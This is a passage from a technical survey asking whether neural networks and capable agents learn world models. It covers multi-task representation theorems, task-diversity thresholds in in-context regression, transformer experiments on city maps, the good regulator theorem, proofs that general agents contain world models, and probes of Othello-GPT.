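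In a smaller example, there are three latent variables, z₁ = x₁x₂, z₂ = x₂x₃ and z₃ = x₁x₂x₃. Computing all three from x has a total degree of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. The tasks z₃, z₁ + z₃, z₂ + z₃ and z₁ + z₂ + z₃ each have degree 3 in x but only degree 1 in z, so computing a task from z instead of x lowers its degree by 2.

| Number of tasks | Cost of direct solutions | Cost with the shared representation |
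|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 11 |

The shared representation is the better option from the fourth task onward. The theorem guarantees this only from the fifth, because it allows for a representation that requires 9 rather than 7.

Tasks that the latent state doesn't simplify contribute nothing to the sum. Zhang and colleagues give the example of reproducing the input exactly. Copying is already a very simple function of the input, so a network can do it without representing anything about how the input arose. Filling in hidden parts of an image is probably a better training task, because knowing what the picture shows makes it much easier.

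### Which representation wins

The inequality holds for any representation that produces savings, so it doesn't show that the winning representation is a model of the true latent state. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if the tasks are random functions of the latent state, with all functions equally likely, then as the number of tasks grows, every representation that keeps the full information has the same average cost.

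Suppose a network could represent two latent variables, z₁ and z₂, each equal to 1 or −1, either directly or by storing z₁ and r = z₁z₂. The task "output z₂" has degree 1 in the true variables but degree 2 in the rival ones, because z₂ = z₁r. For the task "output z₁z₂", the degrees are reversed. If both tasks are equally common, neither representation has a lower average degree.

The tie breaks if simple functions of the true variables are more common among the tasks. In the main theorem, each task is generated by drawing a random degree, with every value from 1 to d possible, and then a random function of z with at most that degree. As the number of tasks goes to infinity, the optimal representation is z itself, up to the order of the variables and their signs.

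The result is striking because most of the tasks can be complicated functions of the latent state, but its premises are demanding. Training must find the simplest solution, there must be infinitely many tasks, and some tasks must have degree 1, meaning that the latent variables themselves are among the answers the network learns to give. Zhang and colleagues suspect that many settings do not need this last condition. The result also assumes, more basically, that the tasks are simple when described in terms of the true state. That seems reasonable for many questions people ask about the physical world, but a network trained on tasks that were simpler in terms of some other variables would do better to learn those.

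Another of their theorems concerns unusual inputs. Suppose training includes only states in which at most r of the latent variables are −1. Under certain conditions on the task, the simplest direct solution fits all of these states perfectly, but its mean squared error over the full range of states is greater than 1. Always answering 0 would give an error of 1, since the correct answers are 1 or −1. The solution that uses the true latent state has no error.

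The theorems also depend on the network's architecture. Degree is a good measure of how hard a function is for the network to implement only if products of variables are natural building blocks for that network. If its building blocks are different but have the same degrees, the main theorem still holds. Otherwise, the representation that is easiest to implement can be a complicated scrambling of the latent state.

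Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the activation function that turns negative numbers into zero. Networks that use it build functions out of straight pieces, so they can approximate x² within the range of their training data but go wrong outside it. Replacing half of these activation functions with ones that leave their input unchanged or square it made the networks much better at extending polynomials beyond that range. In simulations of thrown and colliding objects, the same change cut a transformer's error on unfamiliar speeds and sizes by more than half. These experiments measured only predictions, so they don't show whether the modified networks also recovered the latent variables.

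### The task-diversity threshold

Two years before these theorems, *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) found a sharp effect of task diversity in a much narrower setting. Each task was a hidden list w of eight numbers. A transformer saw up to 16 examples of the form y = w·x + noise, one after another, and had to predict y for each new x. The list w is the latent state, which the network has to infer from the examples. During training, w always came from a fixed pool of M lists.

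There are two sensible ways to solve this. One is to compare the examples with every list in the pool and average the lists, giving each a weight proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors) / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the best possible method if w always comes from the pool, but it does badly on new tasks. The other is ridge regression, which calculates w directly from the examples as

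ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X holds the inputs and y the answers. Ridge regression works for lists that the network has never seen.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved as if it had memorised the pool. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks (2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵). More training data per task brought the transformer closer to the memorising method below this threshold and closer to ridge regression above it. A smaller transformer had a threshold of about 2,900 tasks (2¹¹·⁵). Penalising large weights lowered the threshold, while adding or widening layers raised it.

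Above the threshold, the network learned a general method, even though memorising the pool would have given a slightly lower loss on the training tasks.

Later work suggests that long enough training might bring memorisation back even above the threshold. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that transformers above the threshold keep getting closer to both the memorising method and ridge regression, and in some cases approach the memorising method faster. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) distinguishes two thresholds. The first arises because memorising takes longer as the number of tasks grows, while the general method takes about the same time to form. The second probably reflects limited capacity, since a network can store and retrieve only so many separate tasks. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026)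 derives separate phases of memorisation and generalisation, which agree with its simulations. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the transition persists when the training tasks have more structure.

Task diversity depends on how widely the tasks are spread as well as how many there are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied the spread by drawing each training task's w from a cap on a sphere, then tested the network on tasks from the opposite side. Transformers generalised to those tasks only when the cap extended to about 120° from its centre, whatever the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, such a cap covers three quarters of the sphere's surface. Transformers trained on a narrower cap learned a specialised solution.

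### Seven tasks on one map

All of these regression tasks are the same problem with different numbers. In Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, small transformers learned different kinds of task about one world, which consisted of the positions of 5,075 real cities on a flat map. Every city had a random identification number, and the networks never saw its coordinates. Seven tasks asked for:

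- the distance between two cities
- the area of the triangle formed by three cities
- an angle between three cities
- the compass direction from one city to another
- the perimeter of a shape with cities at its corners
- whether a city lies inside the outline of a group of others
- whether two line segments between cities cross

Networks trained on any one of the first six tasks learned it well, and linear probes recovered the cities' coordinates from the networks' activations almost perfectly. So one kind of task was enough to produce a readable map. This doesn't contradict the theorem about single tasks, which assumes that the input encodes the whole latent state. In this experiment, the network must store the map in its weights, and the distance task alone covers nearly 13 million pairs of cities.

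The maps were laid out differently, however. Plots of the activations showed thread-like shapes for the distance task, a surface for angles and separate clusters for compass directions. To compare layouts, Park used centered kernel alignment, or CKA. For each network, one lists the activations for every city, subtracts the average, and makes a table of the inner products between all pairs of cities. If K and L are the tables for two networks, then

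CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The score is between 0 and 1. Rotating a representation, or making all of it larger or smaller by the same factor, leaves the score unchanged.

If four cities lie at the corners of a square, and one network stores an exact map of them while another stores only their latitudes, the networks' CKA is 0.71. If the second network instead stores the whole map stretched to twice its width, the CKA is 0.86. A linear probe would recover the coordinates equally well from the exact and stretched maps, so CKA measures something that probe accuracy misses. Two networks can also have a CKA of 0.85 and still differ considerably.

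CKA was as low as 0.48 between networks trained on different single tasks, excluding the crossing task, but always above 0.84 between networks trained on different pairs of tasks. Even networks with no task in common averaged about 0.85 in the later layers, and training on three tasks did not raise this average further. Networks trained on the same tasks from different random starting weights also became more alike.

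*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA can be misleading. CKA gives unrelated representations a positive score of roughly d/n, where d is the number of activations and n is the number of inputs compared, so wider networks can look more alike even if they have nothing in common. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for this and for the number of layers compared, most of the evidence for convergence in overall layout disappeared. The evidence that networks place the same items near each other remained, and Huh and colleagues mainly used this kind of measure.

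That problem does not explain the results for cities, because d/n is only 0.06 (256 activations and about 4,500 cities) and is the same for networks with one task and with two. The number of distinct examples is still a confound, though. Every network trained on 42 million rows, but each task had its own million distinct examples, so networks with two tasks saw twice as many as networks with one. Park attributes the convergence to task diversity rather than the amount of data. Comparing these networks with ones trained on two million distinct examples of a single task would test this directly.

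Additional tasks also helped the network learn the crossing task, which it failed completely to learn alone but learned when the task was paired with any of the others. Park suggests that the second task supplied coordinates that the network could then use for crossing. After the network was trained on all seven tasks, the world map appeared in a plot of the activations' main directions of variation, without a probe. *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, which describes the same kind of experiment, explains that the map is present in all the networks and that multi-task training makes it larger until it dominates those directions.

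### Adding new cities to the map

If a network uses one map for every task, it should be able to learn a new city through one task and then use it in the others. Park tested this by inventing 100 cities in the Atlantic and training the seven-task network further on examples that included them. Learning the new cities through the angle task improved performance on them in all the other tasks, but learning them through the distance task improved performance only on that task.

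The distance task also interfered with the others. Training on the distance task together with another task often taught the network less about the new cities than the better of the two tasks did alone, even though adding correct examples should not reduce what the network learns. When the further training included the distance task, a probe trained on the original cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much as when it didn't. The new cities' position in the ocean was not the cause, because the network placed them as accurately as any others when they were part of training from the start. A network with about four times as many weights had the same problem.

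Park calls distance a "divergent" task because networks trained on it alone had representations unlike the others. Puzzlingly, this still mattered in a network that had learned all seven tasks together. Park hypothesizes that gradient descent stored the new cities in parts of the representation that only the distance task used. The evidence for this is correlational and comes from small networks of one design. But it suggests that a network can use a shared map for existing cities without using it to learn about new ones, which is one way for a representation to be fractured.

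### Integers and permutations

*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) found a weaker and less regular effect. Meng, Yang and colleagues trained networks on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks about whole numbers, such as addition, greatest common divisors and reversing digits. In a parallel experiment, the tasks were about permutations, which are orderings of the numbers from 1 to n. One task was to count descents, the places where a number is followed by a smaller one.

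The input contains the full integer or permutation, so there is no hidden state, unlike with the cities. Meng and colleagues tested whether training on more tasks made the networks' activations more informative about properties the networks had not been trained to calculate. They measured this with R², the share of the variation in a property that a linear probe predicts.

For integers, the transformers' R² rose steadily from 0.200 with one task to 0.371 with sixteen. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are simpler networks without attention, showed no such trend. The MLPs had only one block of layers, compared with four in the transformers, so depth may explain part of the difference.

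For permutations, the average R² was 0.207 with 1 task, 0.259 with 2, 0.272 with 4, 0.308 with 8 and 0.301 with 16. An untrained transformer scored 0.215. Training on one property therefore didn't make the others easier to decode than they were from an untrained network, and training on eight or sixteen raised the average R² by less than 0.1 above the untrained score.

How well the networks learned a new task depended heavily on which tasks they had trained on before. Meng and colleagues gave the integer networks 20 examples of finding the predecessor of a number, n − 1. None had trained on this task, but some had trained on finding the successor, n + 1.

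| Transformer's earlier training | Accuracy on predecessors after 20 examples |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 4 tasks, without successor | 0.3% |
| 8 tasks, including successor | 72.2% |
| The same tasks with successor removed | 16.6% |
| 16 tasks, including successor | 21.0% |
| The same 16 tasks, twice as much training | 36.1% |

Removing one closely related task lowered accuracy by more than 55 percentage points. Even after training on eight tasks, a network given 20 examples of a new task without such a close relative had low accuracy: 8.2% on modular addition, 0.9% on least common multiples and 0% on sorting.

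Part of the drop from eight to sixteen tasks comes from the design of the experiment. Every network trained on a total of 1.28 million examples, so those with sixteen tasks had only about 80,000 per task. Their accuracy on ordinary addition was 35%, compared with 86% for networks with eight tasks. Doubling the training of the sixteen-task network recovered some of its ability to learn predecessors, but it remained well behind the eight-task networks.

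The permutation networks also benefited less from earlier training than they first seemed to. After 20 examples of a new property, networks trained earlier on one task reached 17% accuracy and those trained on sixteen reached 34%, but a network with no earlier training also reached 34% using a different learning rate. When both used the same rate, earlier training on sixteen tasks gave an advantage of 11.7 or 3.0 percentage points, depending on the rate.

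Some evidence suggests that related tasks produce related representations. For example, the number of descents in a permutation equals the number of "recoils" in its inverse. Pairs of networks trained on related properties like these had an average CKA of 0.14, compared with 0.09 for other pairs. Both scores are low, since unrelated activations of this size would be expected to score 0.06. A more convincing test gave one network a permutation and the other its inverse, or whichever transformation connected their two properties. The correct transformation raised CKA above both controls for all eight pairs of properties. But when each network was trained on four properties, networks with more related pairs between them were not consistently more alike.

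### What the tasks need to have in common

The theorem about shared representations helps to explain these differences. Only the sum of the savings matters, and it can be large for a few closely related tasks and zero for a hundred unrelated ones. Predecessor and successor require almost the same procedure for carrying digits, so learning one makes the other much easier, but that procedure is of little use for sorting a list.

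Tasks can also be too similar. A thousand questions about latitude would not require a network to represent longitude. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that representations can converge on a shared model of reality as long as the tasks together span the space of the underlying data. The tasks must overlap enough for a shared representation to be useful, but differ enough to cover the whole state.

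The seven geometric tasks meet both conditions unusually well. Nearly all of them depend on both coordinates of every city involved, but in different ways, which may be why two tasks were enough to align the networks. The earlier experiments needed thousands of regression tasks partly because each one added only another instance of the same problem. Even when tasks are mathematically related, a network won't necessarily reuse what it learns from one for another. Distance depends on the same coordinates as the other six tasks, yet it was the one that interfered with them.

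The number of tasks is therefore a poor measure of the pressure towards a world model unless one also knows how the tasks are related. Theorems about agents rely on a similar condition, that an agent can achieve many different goals in one environment. Even a network trained only to predict moves in a board game has, in effect, many related tasks, because it must make a new prediction about the same board at every position.

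## Must a generally capable agent contain a model of its environment?

The arguments from selection, compression and task diversity are about what training favours. A stronger claim is that any agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment, whatever its design and however it learned. If so, competence alone is evidence of a world model. An agent here is anything with a policy, which is a rule that maps its observations, and its goal if it has one, to an action.

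### Distant rewards

The informal argument is that an agent's score depends on how its actions affect the environment, so a learning method that uses scores to improve the agent's actions also builds some information about the environment into the agent. The amount depends on how far the reward is from the action.

Suppose a controller opens and closes a valve and scores higher when a field is moist. If the valve waters the field directly, the rule "open when the field is dry" works well. If the water first runs through a reservoir and a canal, opening the valve affects the field two days later, after rain and other farms' pumps have changed the water levels in both. The best setting today then depends on the reservoir, the canal, the weather and whatever affects them. With each further step between action and reward, the best action depends on more of the environment.

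This is a reason to expect some modelling, but not a guarantee of it. Many of the influences may cancel out, so that the agent can choose well from the reservoir's level alone. A rule that keeps the reservoir full may also collect so much of the available reward that little feedback remains to improve on it. The least convincing step is the claim that an agent that does not yet know where its reward comes from will tend to learn everything about its environment. Learning takes resources, and gradient descent only follows changes that improve the score.

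### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt to prove a stronger claim is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). It claims that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to (have the same structure as) the system it regulates.

In their setting, the system is in some state, the regulator picks an action, and the two together fix an outcome. The regulator is successful if the outcomes have low entropy,

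H = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs. Now suppose that in some state the regulator picks at random between two actions with different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by always taking the action whose outcome is more common overall. The best regulators therefore never mix actions that have different outcomes, and the simplest of them use a single action in each state.

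The theorem establishes only that the action is a function of the state, and Conant and Ashby count this function as a model. That description makes some sense for a heater with a different setting for each outdoor temperature, because the settings correspond to the weather. But if closing the shutters keeps the room at 20°C in any weather, then the rule "always close the shutters" is just as successful and simpler, and it contains no information about the weather.

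Wentworth says in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the 1970 paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen on a mathematical paper. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main result correct but trivial.

Wentworth repairs the theorem by adding an information bottleneck. In his version, the regulator sees some data, stores a summary of them, and only later receives one of many possible problems to solve. For example, it might read a barometer in the morning and keep a note. In the evening, when it can no longer read the barometer, it is given the odds for a bet on tomorrow's rain. If the bet is always at even odds, the note needs only one bit, for whether rain is more likely than not. If the bet can be at any odds, the note has to contain the probability itself, because at some odds the best decision differs between a 60% and a 70% chance of rain. With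 enough variety in the later problems, the smallest sufficient note contains the probability of every state of the system given the data.

This is the same object as the belief states that Shai and colleagues read from transformers. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* builds on one of Wentworth's variants and allows partly random outcomes. But these theorems are about the current state and don't show that a regulator must encode how its actions change that state.

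### Choices that reveal a probability

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a result about the dynamics of an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. These probabilities stay fixed, and the agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other.

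The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. These goals can be arranged in sequences, and an agent achieves a composite goal by completing any one of several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine in a series of exact steps or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth n of a composite goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

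An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest chance that any policy could achieve. If the best policy would get the machine repaired or reported half the time, an agent with δ = 0.04 must do so at least 48% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent is deterministic, but nothing else about how it works or how it learned.

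Richens and colleagues prove that a generally capable agent's policy determines every transition probability in its environment to within a known error. They estimate these probabilities by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and seeing which one it pursues.

Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3, and we want to work out this number from a robot's choices. The robot must step left or right, then press the button ten times. If it steps left, it succeeds when the door opens at most k times. If it steps right, it succeeds when the door opens more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its only important decision is the first step, and the better choice depends on k.

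| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

An optimal robot switches from right to left at k = 3. The algorithm subtracts 0.5 from this k and divides by the number of presses, 10, to get an estimate of 0.25. With 100 presses, the robot would switch at k = 30 and the estimate would be 0.295. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the complete dynamics.

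A less capable robot might switch too early or too late. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anything from 0.15 to 0.35. It couldn't switch at 1, because stepping left would then give it a 15% chance of success, compared with 85% for stepping right.

### How accurate the model has to be

Each press adds two sub-goals, one for reaching the button and pressing it and one for the result. Ten presses and the first step therefore make a goal of depth 21. In terms of depth, the error of the estimate P̂ satisfies

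|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, the bound is 0.10 at depth n = 50 and 0.01 at n = 5,000. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. If an agent has only a tenth of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.9), the bound still falls to 0.01 at a depth of about 48,000.

The error bound is loose for rare transitions. If P = 0.001, the bound at n = 50 and δ = 0.04 is 0.0065, more than six times P. An agent can therefore meet the conditions without representing the transition as possible. The argument from compression has a similar gap for rare facts.

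But a goal can be deep without requiring a world model. An agent that moves at random is certain to visit 5,000 given states in order if it has no time limit, because every state is reachable from every other. The robot's choice reveals the door's probability only because it is between two gambles whose odds depend on that probability.

This gives "general" a rather special meaning. Someone who can build a house has mastered a deep goal, but may be poor at judging whether a door will open more than 1,250 times in 2,500 attempts. A builder can also manage without knowing such probabilities by retrying any step that fails. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof uses only a small set of simple goals, and that other sets would probably work too. That is plausible, but the result would apply to far more agents if someone proved it for the kinds of goals people actually set.

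### One step ahead, or one reward

Richens and colleagues' second theorem covers agents whose goals all concern the next step. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to produce the desired state. If pressing the button opens the door with probability 0.3 and kicking the door opens it with probability 0.2, the agent presses the button. It would do the same if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.003 and 0.002. Even a policy that is optimal for every such goal therefore ranks the actions without limiting the value of any single transition probability.

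An agent that maximises one reward over the long run also reveals far less than one with many goals. In a world with S states and A actions, a policy that picks one action for each state is one of A^S possibilities. Suppose we start out treating all possible dynamics as equally likely. Swapping the labels of two actions in one state turns a world in which one policy is best into an equally likely world in which another policy is best. Every policy therefore has the same chance of being the best one, and ties have probability zero. Learning which policy is optimal gives us

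log₂(A^S) = S log₂ A bits

of information about the dynamics. This holds for any reward that depends only on the state, as long as it isn't the same everywhere.

With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy contains 46 bits of information. The environment's dynamics have 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free parameters, because the 20 probabilities for each state and action must add up to 1. The policy therefore has about one bit for every 41 parameters, which is too little to reconstruct the dynamics.

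The agent may store more than can be inferred from its policy, but if so, the reason must be how it learned rather than its success. The theorems about shared representations also require many tasks.

### Extracting a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained ten agents on each length of record, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. They used a simpler algorithm that offers the agent a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. The table gives the average error of the probabilities they recovered.

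| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of training | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

At every depth tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still worked because the agents did well on average. As training let them handle goals of greater depth n with an average failure rate of 0.04, the error fell roughly as 1/√n, as in the theorem.

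Increasing the depth beyond 50 hardly improved the estimates. The remaining error presumably came from the agents themselves, because even 10,000 steps, spread over 100 combinations of state and action, give only about 100 observations of each.

The experiment is weak evidence about neural networks, because the agents were designed to contain a world model. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its record and planned with them. The algorithm used only the agents' choices, so the test shows that it's possible to recover a model from behaviour alone. It can't show that a network without a built-in model would learn one.

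Richens and colleagues hope to use such methods to audit capable agents whose internal workings are inaccessible. The number of questions is an obstacle because the algorithm has to examine every combination of state, action and outcome. They point out that a binary search over k would reduce the number of questions for each combination, but the number of combinations would still be enormous in any realistic environment.

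### Agents that adapt to a changed environment

A year earlier, Richens and Everitt had proved a related theorem about agents that cope with changes to their environment. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* sets out the argument. The environment is a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and one variable is the agent's utility. The agent receives a description of how the environment has changed and responds with a policy for the changed version.

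The proof again uses the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose carrying an umbrella reduces utility by 1 and getting wet reduces it by 5. We tell the agent that the sky will be dark with probability q and otherwise clear, and that rain never falls from a clear sky. If rain follows a dark sky with probability p, the agent should take the umbrella whenever 5qp is greater than 1. If an optimal agent switches at q = 0.25, then p must be 0.8. By carefully choosing what to change in the environment, one can start from the variables closest to utility and work back through their causes.

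For almost all environments that meet the assumptions, we can work out from an optimal agent's responses every variable that influences utility, the arrows between these variables and their probabilities. From a nearly optimal agent's responses, we can work out only part of this, with errors that grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall from optimal performance when that shortfall is small.

One very restrictive assumption is that the agent's decision affects its utility directly and doesn't change the rest of the environment. Taking an umbrella meets this condition because it doesn't change the weather, but walking across a room violates it. The theorem therefore excludes most agents that act on their surroundings over many steps, which are the agents the 2025 theorem covers.

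Telling the agent exactly what has changed also seems unnatural. In a comment on the summary, one of the theorem's authors replies that adapting to an unknown change from observations alone is strictly harder, so an agent that can do it must also have learned the causal model.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals, because many causal structures are compatible with the same transition probabilities. Suppose a barometer reading and a storm always change together, and none of the agent's actions affects one without the other. To plan for any goal, the agent needs only the probability of each combination at the next step, not whether the reading causes the storm or the reverse. But if somebody jams the barometer, the agent needs to know which causes which to predict whether the storm will be affected.

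### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent is deterministic and sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, though its result for agents that see only part of the state is weaker than it sounds.

An agent that tosses a coin to decide between left and right has a chance of success of exactly one half for every k. This is always at least half of the best possible chance, so the agent satisfies δ = 0.5 even though its choices give no information about the door. Cifuentes shows that the result still holds for agents that choose at random when δ is below 0.5, with a somewhat larger error. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.04 and a depth of about 5,000, his bound is 0.013 instead of 0.010. This extension is important for neural networks because their policies usually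 assign a probability to each action.

He also shows that much simpler goals are enough. In the original proof, "at most k openings" covers a huge number of sequences of results. Cifuentes has the robot choose between just two, such as "the door opens on the first press" and "the door stays shut for s presses in a row". If P = 0.3, the second has a probability of 0.7³ ≈ 0.34 for three presses and 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24 for four. An optimal robot therefore chooses the second sequence when s is three and the first when s is four, and those two choices show that P is between 0.28 and 0.32. The error now shrinks as log n / n. This partly answers the worry that the theorem requires unusual skills, since comparing the chances of two short sequences is a more ordinary task than predicting a count.

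The extension to hidden states is counterintuitive because the agent's choices reveal the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. A blind robot that moves at random will eventually press a button ten times, and each press will open a door with the same probability. The robot must know that probability to choose its first step well, but it never has to know where it is or whether it has achieved the goal.

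The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect such an agent to represent the latent state, which is the part of a world model that a network trained on chess moves would need. Cifuentes points out that the conclusion can fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. When all states look alike, an agent can be optimal for those goals whatever the dynamics are. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long, because moving at random would no longer be the best strategy.

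### In what sense the agent "contains" a model

A procedure can turn the agent's policy into an approximation of the environment's dynamics. Richens and colleagues take this to mean that the agent contains a world model, but they make clear that they haven't shown that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan.

The algorithm could recover the environment's dynamics from an agent that only uses a lookup table. In the world with 20 states and 5 actions, goals with 25 attempts at a transition have 25 informative values of k for each of the 1,900 free parameters. A table of 47,500 first steps would therefore answer every question in the proof. Another 400 entries, giving one action for each pair of current state and destination, would allow the agent to return for the next attempt. This agent would perform optimally on all of these goals, although no entry in its table holds a probability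 or predicts what happens next.

Such a table is not a world model by Li and colleagues' definition, and the theorem doesn't show that a simple function could read the dynamics from an agent's activations. Richens and colleagues argue that the activations must encode the model, because the policy is a function of them. But the activations produced by one goal only have to determine the next action. The door's probability comes from comparing the agent's choices across many goals, so the information could be spread through the weights without appearing in readable form.

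*An Illustrated Summary* makes a similar objection to the causal theorem, which it considers a result about behaviour rather than structure. It adds that the recovered model depends on which variables the researcher asks about, whereas a model inside the agent should have its own categories. The model recovered under the 2025 theorem also depends on the researcher's choices, because the researcher must write the goals in terms of the environment's states.

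Research on artificial life has produced many systems that do their tasks with apparently no model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment. They accept that a model may depend on this outside interpreter, which makes one very easy to find, but finding one reveals less about what is inside the agent.

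Richens and colleagues also warn that using causal interventions as evidence of a world model risks circularity, because an agent that responds well to interventions must already have a causal model. This evidence is not circular, though, because researchers measure whether the network responds consistently instead of assuming that it does, and the network can fail the test.

Their method can also miss knowledge that a probe would find. If an agent has an accurate model but plans badly with it, its choices are weak evidence of what the model contains. If one assumes instead that the agent is competent by the standards of its own model, the same algorithm recovers the agent's beliefs about the environment's dynamics, whether or not they are accurate.

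The lookup table also suggests that limited capacity could connect a network's behaviour to its internal structure. The table needs 47,500 stored answers for questions that could be answered with 1,900 probabilities and some arithmetic, and the difference grows with the number of attempts. A network too small to store its answers separately must compute them from something shorter, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. This inference assumes that capacity is limited and that training finds the shorter solution, which is also the premise of the argument from compression.

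## What have probes found in networks trained on board games?

Board games suit the study of world models because the researcher knows the true state exactly and the network never receives it. A list of Othello moves gives only the square played on each move, and the data contains neither the colours of the discs nor the rules that determine them. A researcher can replay the list on a real board and compare each square with what a probe reads from the activations. If the researcher edits the activations to represent a different board, they can also use the rules to predict exactly which moves should become legal.

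In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and every trapped disc changes colour. A disc placed on move 5 may flip several times by move 40, so its colour depends on many of the moves in between.

### Othello-GPT

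In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in games of Othello. Each of the 60 squares that players can fill was a token, and the weights started out random, so the network began with no information about which squares are neighbours. One version was trained on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and another on about 140,000 championship games.

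On new games, the synthetic version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, the championship version's 5.17%, and an untrained network's 93.29%. Memorisation can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, still only 0.02% of the network's predictions on unseen sequences were illegal.

They then trained a probe for each square to predict whether it was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer.

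| Network | Linear probe: error | Probe with hidden layer: error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe with a hidden layer could in principle have computed the board state itself instead of decoding it from the network. But on the untrained network, this probe was barely more accurate than a linear one, so most of the information it decoded from the trained network came from training.

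To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations x by gradient descent,

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's output is from the board they wanted and α sets the size of each step. In one example, they edited a single layer and the next layer restored the original disc, so they edited five layers in turn. They then compared the network's N most probable moves with the N moves that were legal on the edited board, counting both illegal moves and omissions. Over 1,000 edits, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions.

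They repeated this with 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorized the right moves for these boards, so this is good evidence that it calculates legal moves from a representation of the squares.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Linear probes had performed poorly, which suggested that the network represented the board in a complicated way. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simple representation in the same network by changing the disc labels from black and white to "mine" (the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent). Linear probes were 99.6% accurate with these labels, but never exceeded about 75% with black and white.

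A linear probe cannot compute a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is, because the conversion requires multiplication. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine (it belongs to the player about to move) and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc's colour is then c = mt, with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe would need a sum am + bt + d that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. Black discs have (m, t) = (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and adding the two sums gives 2d, so d must be positive. White discs have (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and adding their sums also gives 2d, so d would have to be negative as well, which is impossible.

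A linear probe for colour can still find the empty squares, which make up about 47% of the board, averaged over a game. If it found all of them and guessed the colour of every disc, it would be right about 73.5% of the time, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured. The hidden layer in the earlier probe presumably did the multiplication that a linear probe can't.

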